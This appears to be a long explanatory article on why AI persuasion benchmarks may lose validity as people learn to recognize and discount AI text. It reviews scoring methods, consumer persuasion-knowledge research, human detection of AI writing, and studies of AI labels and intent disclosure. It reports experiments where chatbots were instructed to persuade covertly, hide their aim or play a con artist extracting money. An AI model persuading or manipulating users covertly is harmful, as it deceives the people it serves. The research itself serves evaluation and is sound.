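# Why persuasion benchmarks may decay as audiences learn to resist AI text

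## What would it mean for a persuasion benchmark to decay?

A persuasion benchmark is a repeatable test that scores how much an AI system changes people's attitudes, beliefs or actions. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can argue for almost any position and keep arguing when someone disagrees. Their developers run persuasion tests before release because a model that can persuade smokers to quit could presumably also persuade pensioners to hand over their savings. Academics run them to learn what makes AI-written arguments persuasive and which people they persuade.

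Most AI benchmarks give the model a fixed task, such as an algebra problem, which is as hard this year as it was last year. A persuasion benchmark measures a model's effect on people, who can change. If they learn to recognize and discount machine-written appeals, an unchanged model may score lower in a few years, and its old score will be a poor guide to what it can do. The benchmark decays when an unchanged model's effect falls over time, or when its old score becomes worse at predicting its present effect. Whether a given drop counts as decay depends on what went into the score.

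### How researchers score persuasion

The standard design is an experiment with a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a very large one in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final opinions, in points on the scale. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, anything else that shifts opinions during a survey (second thoughts, boredom, a tendency to give milder ratings the second time) should affect both groups equally and cancel out.

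The meaning of a persuasion score depends on what researchers have the control group do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared people who chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro with people who read information cards slanted the same way. Its results therefore measure the model's effect relative to the cards. On health questions, a model with a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. Against a control group that read nothing, the same conversations might have looked mildly persuasive.

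Persuasion studies can measure more than attitudes. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to sign a petition, or to give up part of their bonus, in line with the view they had just expressed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted real donations to a charity and compared AI with professional fundraisers, which provides both a behavioral measure and a human baseline. The seven earlier studies that Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* variously measured persuasion by attitude change, policy support, intentions, compliance, and readers' ratings of how effective a message seemed.

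Ratings of a message's persuasiveness may not show whether it changes minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who think well of a message are often the people it persuades, but raising their opinion of the message need not change their attitude. This matters for ChangeMyView, a test that OpenAI built from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), models wrote replies to existing posts, and human evaluators graded those replies and human ones from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. The score is the probability that a random model reply earns a higher grade than a random human reply. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored roughly 80 to 90%. The graders were not the people who had posted the opinions, so a model could score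 this high without changing anyone's mind.

Persuasion also depends on format. In the British experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more than the message did.

Human participants cost money, and no ethics board would let a researcher try to recruit them into terrorism, so researchers also use automated tests in which a second model plays the audience. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target, which is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. The released version of o1 obtained a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but collected only 4% of the money on offer, so the two measures of success give quite different results. In a companion game, MakeMeSay, the persuader wins if it gets the other model to say a codeword without that model guessing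 what the codeword is.

The safety organization FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval leaves the audience's response out of its score. In the eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a model argues with a simulated person about one of 600 topics, and an evaluator model judges only whether the latest message tries to persuade. The score could therefore stay the same even if audiences became immune to AI persuasion, though safety training does change it. In a later round, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI found almost no compliance on extreme topics from GPT and Claude models, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

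### The audience inside the number

A persuasion score depends on the audience and the setting as well as the model. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating the audience's effect. Of 274 Americans, about half did a tutorial in which they played a language model in training, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. An agent built on GPT-4o then tried to get them to donate to charity, give money for no stated cause (the MakeMePay task, with a human as the target) or book a featured hotel. The odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower among people who had done the tutorial. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a 4% reduction to a 65% one. But both groups faced the same agent, and a short lesson was enough to change its score.

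Nationality may matter as well. Akbulut and colleagues ran their study in Britain, the United States and India, and outcomes in India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so part of the gap may come from differences in how readily people sign or spend in general, regardless of the model.

The test setting affects persuasion scores at least as much. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares fifteen models on nine published automated tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero. Some of this disagreement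 comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument, but it scored close to zero on MakeMePay because it declined to play the con artist in nearly every round. A developer who tightens a model's safety training can therefore lower its persuasion score without any change in the audience or in the model's skill.

How models rank on a persuasion test can depend on the simulated audience. One of the nine tests asks the model to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, with one persona that is easy to persuade and another that is hard. The models that did better on the easy persona tended, if anything, to do worse on the hard one (a correlation of −0.30). Changing the model that plays the audience affected rankings less. On two other tests, the rankings with a Claude model as the audience correlated at 0.77 and 0.83 with the originals.

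### Three kinds of decay

The simplest kind of decay is a fall in a fixed model's persuasive effect. To measure it, a tester has to run the same model, prompt and topics again in later years on new participants, so that only the audience differs. Keeping the model fixed can be difficult because its developer may update it without changing its name. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, whose effects were 8.6 and 11.8 points. A tester who treated them as the same model might have attributed the effect of OpenAI's update to a change in the audience.

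A persuasion benchmark can also decay when the ranking of persuaders changes. People presumably learn to distrust particular features, such as a house style, so a model that shows those features strongly will lose more of its effect than one that does not. An old ranking would still be useful if resistance cut every model's effect by the same share.

The last kind of decay is harder to notice because no score falls. A test with a simulated audience keeps returning the same result while real people become more resistant, so it becomes steadily less informative about them. In MakeMePay, for example, the target is a fixed model that will be as easy to persuade in 2030 as it was in 2024, however much people learn about chatbot scams in the meantime.

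This presupposes that the simulation matched people to begin with, and the evidence for that is weak. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models replies from the Reddit forum and asked whether each would change the original poster's view. Agreement with the posters' own verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ran from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with one another a good deal more. People were likelier to yield to replies that brought in something new, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. (The verdicts come from a collection published in 2016, so even the human side of this comparison records an audience from before chatbots.)

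*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more favorable results. The study matched simulated people one-to-one with 391 real ones. When the models knew a participant's starting opinion, five of six showed no overall bias in the final opinions they simulated. Yet the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones and by smaller steps, and they could not pick out the comments that people found convincing. The models may therefore have matched the average for the wrong reasons, in which case there is little reason to expect the match to last.

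*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that simulated rankings of persuaders are coarser than they look. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It compared five leading models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the proposition was true (or false). The naive persuader came second of six when the audience was an ordinary language model, and last when the audience tracked its beliefs in an explicit probability network. The network version was only marginally better at reproducing what particular people had done, so its ranking may also be unreliable. Still, a test that ranks simple repetition second has little validity even before any decay.

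Three other things can make a persuasion score misleading even if the audience learns nothing. The first is saturation. A percentile stops at 100 and a target with $100 can't lose more than that, so strong persuaders bunch together at the top and the test can no longer separate them. The second is leaked test items, which usually push scores up. The ChangeMyView posts are public and MakeMePay is open source, so a later model may have trained on them. The third is that a person's changed attitude fades. A month after the British conversations, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Decay, by contrast, is a difference between audiences years apart, each measured at the same interval after meeting the persuader. Attitudes could fade just as quickly in every year's audience without the benchmark decaying.

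### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model moves people who do not discount its words by *c* points. A share *r* of the audience, the recognition rate, notices the feature it has learned to distrust, and those people lose a fraction *d* of the effect, the discount. They move by *c*(1 − *d*) and everyone else moves by *c*. The average over the whole audience is

measured effect = *r* × *c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*) × *c* = *c*(1 − *rd*).

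The table uses invented figures throughout.

| Invented case | *c* | *r* | *d* | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first test | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Same model, warier audience | 12 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Stronger model, warier audience | 16.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Stronger model, simulated audience that never learned | 16.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.3 |

The original model loses more than a quarter of its score without changing. The stronger model then scores 9, as the original first did. Anyone who saw only the two 9s would conclude that persuasive power had not changed, even though its effect on an unguarded person had risen by more than a third. That matters if some of the population is still unguarded, and it matters to a developer whose capability threshold (the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards) is based on the score. Testing on the simulated audience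 produces the opposite error, because the score reflects the stronger model but not the warier public.

The same arithmetic can reverse rankings. If model A has a *c* of 12 and model B has a *c* of 10, and both have a discount of 0.5 and a recognition rate of 0.3, A leads by 10.2 to 8.5. If people then learn to spot A's style, and its recognition rate rises to 0.9 while B's stays at 0.3, A drops to 6.6 and B leads.

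The formula is a simplification. It assumes that people who recognize AI text are otherwise no harder to persuade than people who don't, which is doubtful, since people who suspect AI may well be harder to persuade in general. It also allows *d* to be negative, if some people trust a machine more than a person. Different combinations of recognition and resistance can produce the same score. An audience in which half the people recognize AI text and are persuaded half as much by it gives the same 9 points as one in which everyone recognizes it and is persuaded a quarter less.

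## Why would people learn to resist persuasion?

The best-known account of how people learn to discount persuasion comes from marketing research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Their model treats persuasion as a kind of game between a persuader, called the agent, and a target, each with their own goals. The target brings three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as mattresses or tax policy, and agent knowledge is about the persuader. Persuasion knowledge covers why people try to persuade, which tactics they use, how those tactics work, whether they are fair, and how one can respond. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing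 tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them.

Persuasion knowledge can have an effect even when it is wrong. A reader who mistakes a sincere product review for a paid one will still resist it.

Young children mostly take what people do at face value. From about the age of eleven, they begin to consider whether someone has a motive for persuading them, and they keep learning as adults. Some of this comes from experience. A shopper who has met four salespeople who all claimed to share his hobbies will doubt the fifth. Much of the rest comes from culture, through parents' warnings, news stories and jokes about used-car dealers, so a tactic can become less effective even on people who have never encountered it. A whole audience could change this way within a few years. Friestad and Wright recognized that a research finding about how well a tactic works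 may therefore hold only until enough people know the tactic.

### One advertisement, step by step

Friestad and Wright call it a "change of meaning" when someone stops seeing an action as neutral and starts to see it as a tactic. For example, a shopper might first see the countdown clock in a mattress advertisement as information about when the price goes up, and later see it as a way to rush them into buying.

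On her first visit, a shopper takes the clock as information about the price. She combines it with her topic knowledge (her old mattress hurts her back, and $600 seems reasonable) and her agent knowledge (she has only heard the company's name on a podcast). She knows the company wants to sell her a mattress, but her persuasion knowledge doesn't include the clock as a sales tactic, so she hurries.

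The next morning she opens the page again and finds the clock back at fifteen minutes. She concludes that the company uses it to stop people from comparing prices, which changes what the clock means to her. This also affects her agent knowledge. A company that invents deadlines may invent customer reviews too, so she may begin to doubt what it says about the mattress.

She can then leave, ignore the clock and judge the mattress on its merits, or wait for a better offer and buy it next month, since she knows there is no deadline. All of these count as coping in the model, because the shopper is pursuing her own goals, and a good mattress may matter more to her than defeating the advertiser. When she later sees a countdown on a hotel website, she will probably dismiss it at once. It is less clear whether she would do the same with a salesman on the phone, or a chatbot that mentions rooms are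 going fast.

Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, produced a change of meaning in the laboratory. Asking people how likely they are to do something can make them more likely to do it, but few people recognize the question as a persuasion tactic. In the study, 108 undergraduates read about Teach for America, which recruits graduates to work as schoolteachers, and could leave an address if they wanted to know more. Among students who were not asked about their intentions, 11.4% left an address. Among those who first had to say how likely they were to join, 34.2% did. A third group answered the same question after reading a short summary of research on the effect of such questions, and only 13.2% left an address.

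So reading one paragraph removed nearly all of the effect. But the groups had only 35 to 38 students each. If one fewer student in the second group had left an address, the difference between the second and third groups would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### When people use what they know

People can know a persuasion tactic and still fall for it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that people are more likely to use what they know about persuasion when a persuasive motive comes readily to mind and when they have mental capacity to spare. Their experiments compared customers, who were busy dealing with a salesperson, with observers who only watched. When the salesperson flattered the customer before a purchase, the motive was obvious, and both groups took it into account. When the flattery came after the purchase,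 the motive was less obvious, and customers were less likely than observers to use their persuasion knowledge and thought the salesperson more sincere.

People who grade a chatbot's messages, as the evaluators in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test did, may be warier than the people those messages would have to persuade in practice. The graders are closer to the observer, while someone arguing with a chatbot has to read, think and type, much like the busy customer.

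Another of Williams and colleagues' experiments separates noticing a persuader from resisting one. Some students said how likely they were to eat fatty foods in the coming week, while others answered an unrelated question. They later chose between rice cakes and chocolate chip cookies in what they thought was a taste test. Of the students who answered the unrelated question, 83% chose cookies, compared with 37% of those asked about fatty foods. But when the question about fatty foods named a sponsor with something to gain, the "Organic Food Growers of America", it had almost no effect, and 78% chose cookies.

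The researchers then made some students count their eye blinks while they answered the sponsored question. Only 39.5% of these students chose cookies, so the question worked again. In a separate check with 28 students, 79% of the blink-counters could pick the sponsor's name from a list, compared with 86% of the others. The distracted students had apparently noticed the sponsor without concluding that it was trying to influence them.

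In the invented example, where the measured effect is *c*(1 − *rd*), the distraction barely changed the recognition rate *r* but cut the discount *d* almost to zero. Similarly, nearly everyone could learn to recognize AI text and still be easy to persuade when tired or in a hurry.

Personality matters too, though perhaps only in ambiguous cases. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The loss-avoiders were more vigilant, but the two groups rated brands alike when a message was blatantly manipulative or gave no hint of manipulation. Gain-seekers who were made suspicious beforehand reacted like the loss-avoiders. A more general obstacle to learning resistance is that people tend to think they are harder to persuade than their peers, so they may learn that a tactic works on others and take no precautions themselves.

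### Does persuasion knowledge weaken persuasion?

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of studies done since Friestad and Wright's model appeared. In most results, as expected, people with more persuasion knowledge do more to cope with persuasion and judge marketers' actions less favorably, but the findings vary considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combines 61 papers on labels that tell readers when an advertiser has paid for a post or an article. The labels increased persuasion knowledge and resistance. But recognizing the content as advertising did not by itself change people's evaluations, so they seem to need to think further about what the advertiser is trying to do.

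People can think poorly of an advertiser and still be persuaded. Experiments on forewarning measure persuasion more directly, because they measure attitudes. Researchers tell some participants that an appeal is coming and compare them with participants who get no warning. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, ran two meta-analyses of these experiments, one of attitudes after the appeal and one of attitudes between the warning and the appeal.

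After the appeal, the warning had made people more resistant. An earlier meta-analysis by William Benoit, which Wood and Quinn set out to extend, had reached the same conclusion from 12 studies. Benoit found a correlation of 0.18 between receiving a warning and resisting the message. That corresponds to a gap between warned and unwarned people of a little over a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely attitudes are spread.

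Before people heard the appeal, however, the warning moved them towards the position they were about to hear, by 0.37 standard deviations across 20 studies. Wood and Quinn attribute this to self-esteem, because people who expect to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. The shift was larger when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade (0.42) than when it gave only the topic and the speaker's position (0.22). In three studies where the warning gave a topic but no position, the shift was small and indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that people were agreeing with the speaker and not just moving to the middle of the scale. The agreement was shallow, and in some experiments opinions returned to where they had been once the researchers cancelled the appeal.

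People seem to respond differently to a warning when the issue affects them personally. Three of the experiments varied these personal stakes. When stakes were high, a warning moved people away from the position they were about to hear argued by 0.23 to 0.35 standard deviations. When stakes were low, it moved them towards that position by 0.02 to 0.35. The samples were small, and none of the six estimates is distinguishable from zero on its own, but the directions were consistent across the three experiments.

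These results suggest that warning participants can distort studies that measure AI persuasion as the change between a first and a second rating. If a tester announces that a chatbot will argue for higher fuel taxes before asking for participants' first ratings, some participants may already have shifted toward supporting the taxes, and the conversation will look less persuasive than it was.

### Counterarguing, reactance and inoculation

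Psychologists have two main explanations for why a warning makes people resist persuasion. The first is counterarguing. People who know what argument is coming prepare objections to it and reasons for their own view. If the warning mentions only an intent to persuade, they can still look for flaws as they read or hear the argument. The second is reactance, the urge to reassert a threatened freedom. People who feel that a speaker wants to take away their freedom to hold an opinion reject the appeal, and they can do so without thinking about the topic.

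The two explanations have different consequences for AI persuasion. People who resist by counterarguing will still give way on subjects they know nothing about, and a stronger model can persuade them again with arguments they cannot answer. Reactance would reduce a model's effect on every subject, however good its arguments were.

The evidence does not clearly favor either reactance or counterarguing. If reactance were the main force, warnings that mention an intent to persuade should produce the most resistance, but when given before the appeal, they produced the most agreement. Benoit found that the amount of time between the warning and the message made no difference. This fits poorly with counterarguing, since people with longer to prepare should have had better replies.

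Inoculation goes further than a warning. In work by the psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s, people who first met a weak version of the case against their own view were better at resisting a strong version later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Clumsy AI text might have a similar effect, since someone who has dismissed a hundred bad chatbot arguments for a policy may have an answer ready for a good one. But it might also lead people to assume that AI text is always clumsy, and so leave them less guarded against skillful AI text.

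A benchmark will decay over several years only if the resistance lasts, and the forewarning experiments cannot show whether it does. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the appeal followed the warning within 15 minutes, and they excluded inoculation studies. The protection from a single inoculation presumably fades as people forget the arguments they practiced on. But people who read AI text every day get a new lesson each time they catch a chatbot trying to sell them something, so they do not have to remember a single lesson for years.

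### Recognition without resistance

Knowing how persuasion works can also make people more trusting. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which people who drew on their persuasion knowledge could think better of a persuader who used a credible tactic, and of the product. Suppose a mattress company offers a money-back guarantee. A shopper who asks why may work out that a company with bad mattresses would soon go broke paying refunds, which gives her more reason to buy than a shopper who notes only that she can return the mattress.

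Persuasion knowledge therefore leads people to cope with a tactic, and whether they resist it depends on what they think of it. In the formula, a tactic that looks better on reflection has a negative discount, so a persuader who uses it gains as more people recognize it.

### What the model predicts for AI text

An "AI" label identifies the writer but not the writer's purpose. If the persuasion knowledge model is right, the label should make a message less persuasive only when it leads readers to infer a motive or tactic they had not already assumed.

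The formula makes this more precise. Let *r* be the share of the audience that suspects a persuasive motive, and suppose that a label raises it from *r*₀ to *r*₁. The effect drops from *c*(1 − *r*₀*d*) to *c*(1 − *r*₁*d*), so

effect lost to the label = *cd*(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

If the label makes nobody more suspicious, *r*₁ equals *r*₀ and nothing is lost, however large the discount.

Two invented cases show the difference, both with a *c* of 12 and a *d* of 0.5. In the first, a political campaign's chatbot argues for the campaign's policy. Nine people in ten suspect a motive with or without the label, so the effect is 6.6 points either way. In the second, a glowing mattress review appears on a forum, and only two readers in ten suspect a motive. When a label reveals that a language model wrote the review, suspicion rises to seven in ten, because a model can't have tried the mattress and someone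 must have had a reason to generate the review. The effect falls from 10.8 points to 7.8.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that an AI label made no meaningful difference to the effect of the campaign's chatbot, whereas disclosing its intent and instructions cut the effect roughly in half. Both results match the model's predictions. But nearly all the participants knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people learn that a chatbot is an AI.

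Revealing a tactic may also change what people think of a chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's effect on them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot that secretly received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. After learning about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The researchers always disclosed the sensing halfway through the session, so fatigue may explain the lower ratings.

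A label also affects agent knowledge, or what readers believe about the source, which the prediction leaves out. A reader who believes chatbots make up statistics will give less weight to a figure once she knows a chatbot supplied it, while a reader who believes chatbots are impartial will give it more. Neither has to suspect a motive. As models improve, people could come to trust AI more or less as a source, and the effect of a label would change accordingly.

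The model implies that getting better at spotting AI text will not do much to make people resist it. They also have to learn that someone may have given the chatbot a goal, and that its helpful manner may serve that goal. They could learn this quickly. If a popular assistant turned out to have been steering its users towards paying advertisers, millions of people might see its answers differently within a week, and a persuasion score from the month before would no longer reflect how people respond.

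## Do readers recognize AI text, and does recognizing it weaken its influence?

Most readers distinguish AI text from human text little better than chance, but a few are right almost every time. The older evidence comes from models that preceded ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions for dating sites, job applications and Airbnb were written by a person or an AI. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy did not help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

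The participants agreed more often than chance would predict because they shared mistaken ideas. They took long words and grammatical errors as signs of a machine, although both were more common in human writing. They also thought mentions of family suggested a human writer, although AI profiles mentioned family just as often. Nonsensical or repetitive text was a real clue. A separate group of readers marked which profiles seemed to have these flaws, and a simple rule based on their marks identified the source 58.8% of the time. The researchers then selected AI profiles with features that people associate with human writers. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

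### Who can spot it

People who often write with AI can do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles. Half of the articles came from American publications, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. The four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles, but they also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI and were confident in their verdicts. The other five, who often used the models for writing, caught 92.7% and mislabeled about 4% of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to hide their origin.

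These five show how accurately people can recognize AI text, but not how common that skill is, because the researchers found one freelancer with a nearly perfect score and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) also reports high accuracy from a small group, with 19 annotators averaging 87.6% across nine languages.

Using AI often does not seem to be enough to learn to recognize its writing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and found that how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. In a study described by Temple University, heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human text. Perhaps the freelancers learned by editing text line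 by line when they knew AI had written it. People who scroll past AI posts rarely find out which posts AI wrote.

The Czech experiment supports this explanation. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who learned the answers only at the end. Without feedback, people tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and when they felt most certain, they were wrong more often than right. It isn't clear why feedback helped here but not in the earlier experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech participants compared two passages side by side, which is easier than judging one alone, and GPT-4o may have had a more consistent style to learn.

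Detection studies published in 2026 mostly suggest that readers struggle to recognize AI text. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) grouped 390 Japanese adults by how they explained their judgments, from "just a feeling" to a search for broader patterns in the text. Those who looked for broader patterns were the most accurate, but their accuracy was still close to chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants gave news fragments written by six models almost the same ratings as fragments written by humans.

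Neither result is strong evidence of how well readers would recognize AI text now. The Japanese survey took place in January 2025, and only one of its eight texts was written by a human. About 98% of the items in the news study were machine-generated, and the models used included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old.

All of these experiments also told people to look for AI, which readers seldom do in ordinary life. In two experiments described by the University of Michigan, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-written personal messages, such as an emailed apology. People who knew that AI had written a message thought worse of the sender. Those told nothing about the source mostly didn't consider that it might be AI, even if they used AI for their own messages. Readers may therefore recognize AI text much less often outside the laboratory than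 in detection tests, at least when a message appears to come from someone they know.

### Why the clues go out of date

A clue is useful only if it is more common in AI text than in human text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "delve" appears in 10% of AI articles and 1% of human ones. A reader who thought an article was equally likely to be AI or human, and then saw the word, should put the chance of AI at 10 in 11, or 91%. If developers retrain their models so that "delve" appears in only 4% of AI articles, and people pick up the word until it appears in 2% of human ones, a reader who still remembers the clue should put the chance at only 67%.

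Model styles can change quickly. One of the expert freelancers caught at least 86% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 16.7% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, because this freelancer relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer. Another relied on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses. Claude overuses different words, and on its articles that freelancer's detection rate fell to 80% and false accusation rate rose to 30%. The other experts coped with the changes, so readers who use several kinds of clue are better protected than those who depend on one.

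AI text still carries traces that a good enough reader can find. In one test in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the model Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 971 of 973 texts. But it attributed nearly every text by two newer Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7 to GPT. Even an excellent detector can name the wrong developer when one company's models start to write like another's. That mistake would matter little to a reader who only wants to know whether a machine wrote something, because when models write alike, a clue learned from one company's model may work on another's.

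People may also be starting to write and talk more like AI. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT often uses rose abruptly after its release. The change looks smaller in other studies. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise in "delve", and it notes that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) compared research abstracts from 2020 with abstracts from 2025 that were very probably written by humans, and found that changes in topic were much larger than any change in style.

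Readers can suspect human writers whose style has not changed, because many features they associate with AI have always been present in human prose. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor falsely accused of using AI for emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a similar accusation. Many readers treat em dashes as a sign of AI, but Interaksyon's *Too many em dashes?* reports that people in a study where this was a popular clue did only slightly better than chance.

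"AI-generated" has also become a general complaint about bad writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Only 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book, but these reviews appeared in all eight categories, including gardening and American history. Some reviewers had evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used the phrase for prose they found shallow or generic.

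If readers also discount human writing that sounds like AI, a test that compares AI with human persuaders could miss the decline. Both would become somewhat less persuasive, but the gap between them might stay the same.

### What happens when people learn that AI wrote a message

Labels make it easier to isolate the effect of recognition, because researchers can choose at random whom to tell that a message came from AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but one group read that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third read nothing about the author.

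Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96) and lowered it by 1.04 points compared with the human label. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Most participants (92%) believed the label they saw, so disbelief does not explain the result. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

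Older participants may be an exception. They responded more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, but age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues tested, and the result was only just significant after they corrected for testing all five. They ran the experiment in July 2024, using messages that relied on evidence and expert endorsement. They expect that a penalty for the AI label could appear if models begin to write in a more personal, human-sounding way, or if public attitudes to AI change.

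Something similar seems to happen in conversation. In an experiment cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, persuasion was similar whether people believed they were talking to an AI or to a person (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, found that people can even be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had said at the start. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

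Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had a position fixed in advance. When they stopped defending their own view, they became more open to the opposing one.

The two findings may be compatible. People may care enough about a conspiracy theory to defend it against anyone, while few will put much effort into defending their exercise schedule against a chatbot. Still, Tomaino's result means that recognizing AI could make people easier to persuade. This effect could also disappear, because chatbots often give way when users push back, and people who notice this may start to argue with them more.

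### What happens when people learn what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure directly in late July 2026. Their 1,500 British participants first gave their opinion on one of 60 policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been fairly persuasive on them in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants then exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that presented itself as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, but not to reveal that goal.

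One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the conversation saying that the content was AI-generated, and a banner with the same message throughout. The third group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure, because the server that ran it had no information about participants' groups.

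| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

After statistical adjustment, the AI label made a difference of 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them almost no new information. In every group, 98 to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

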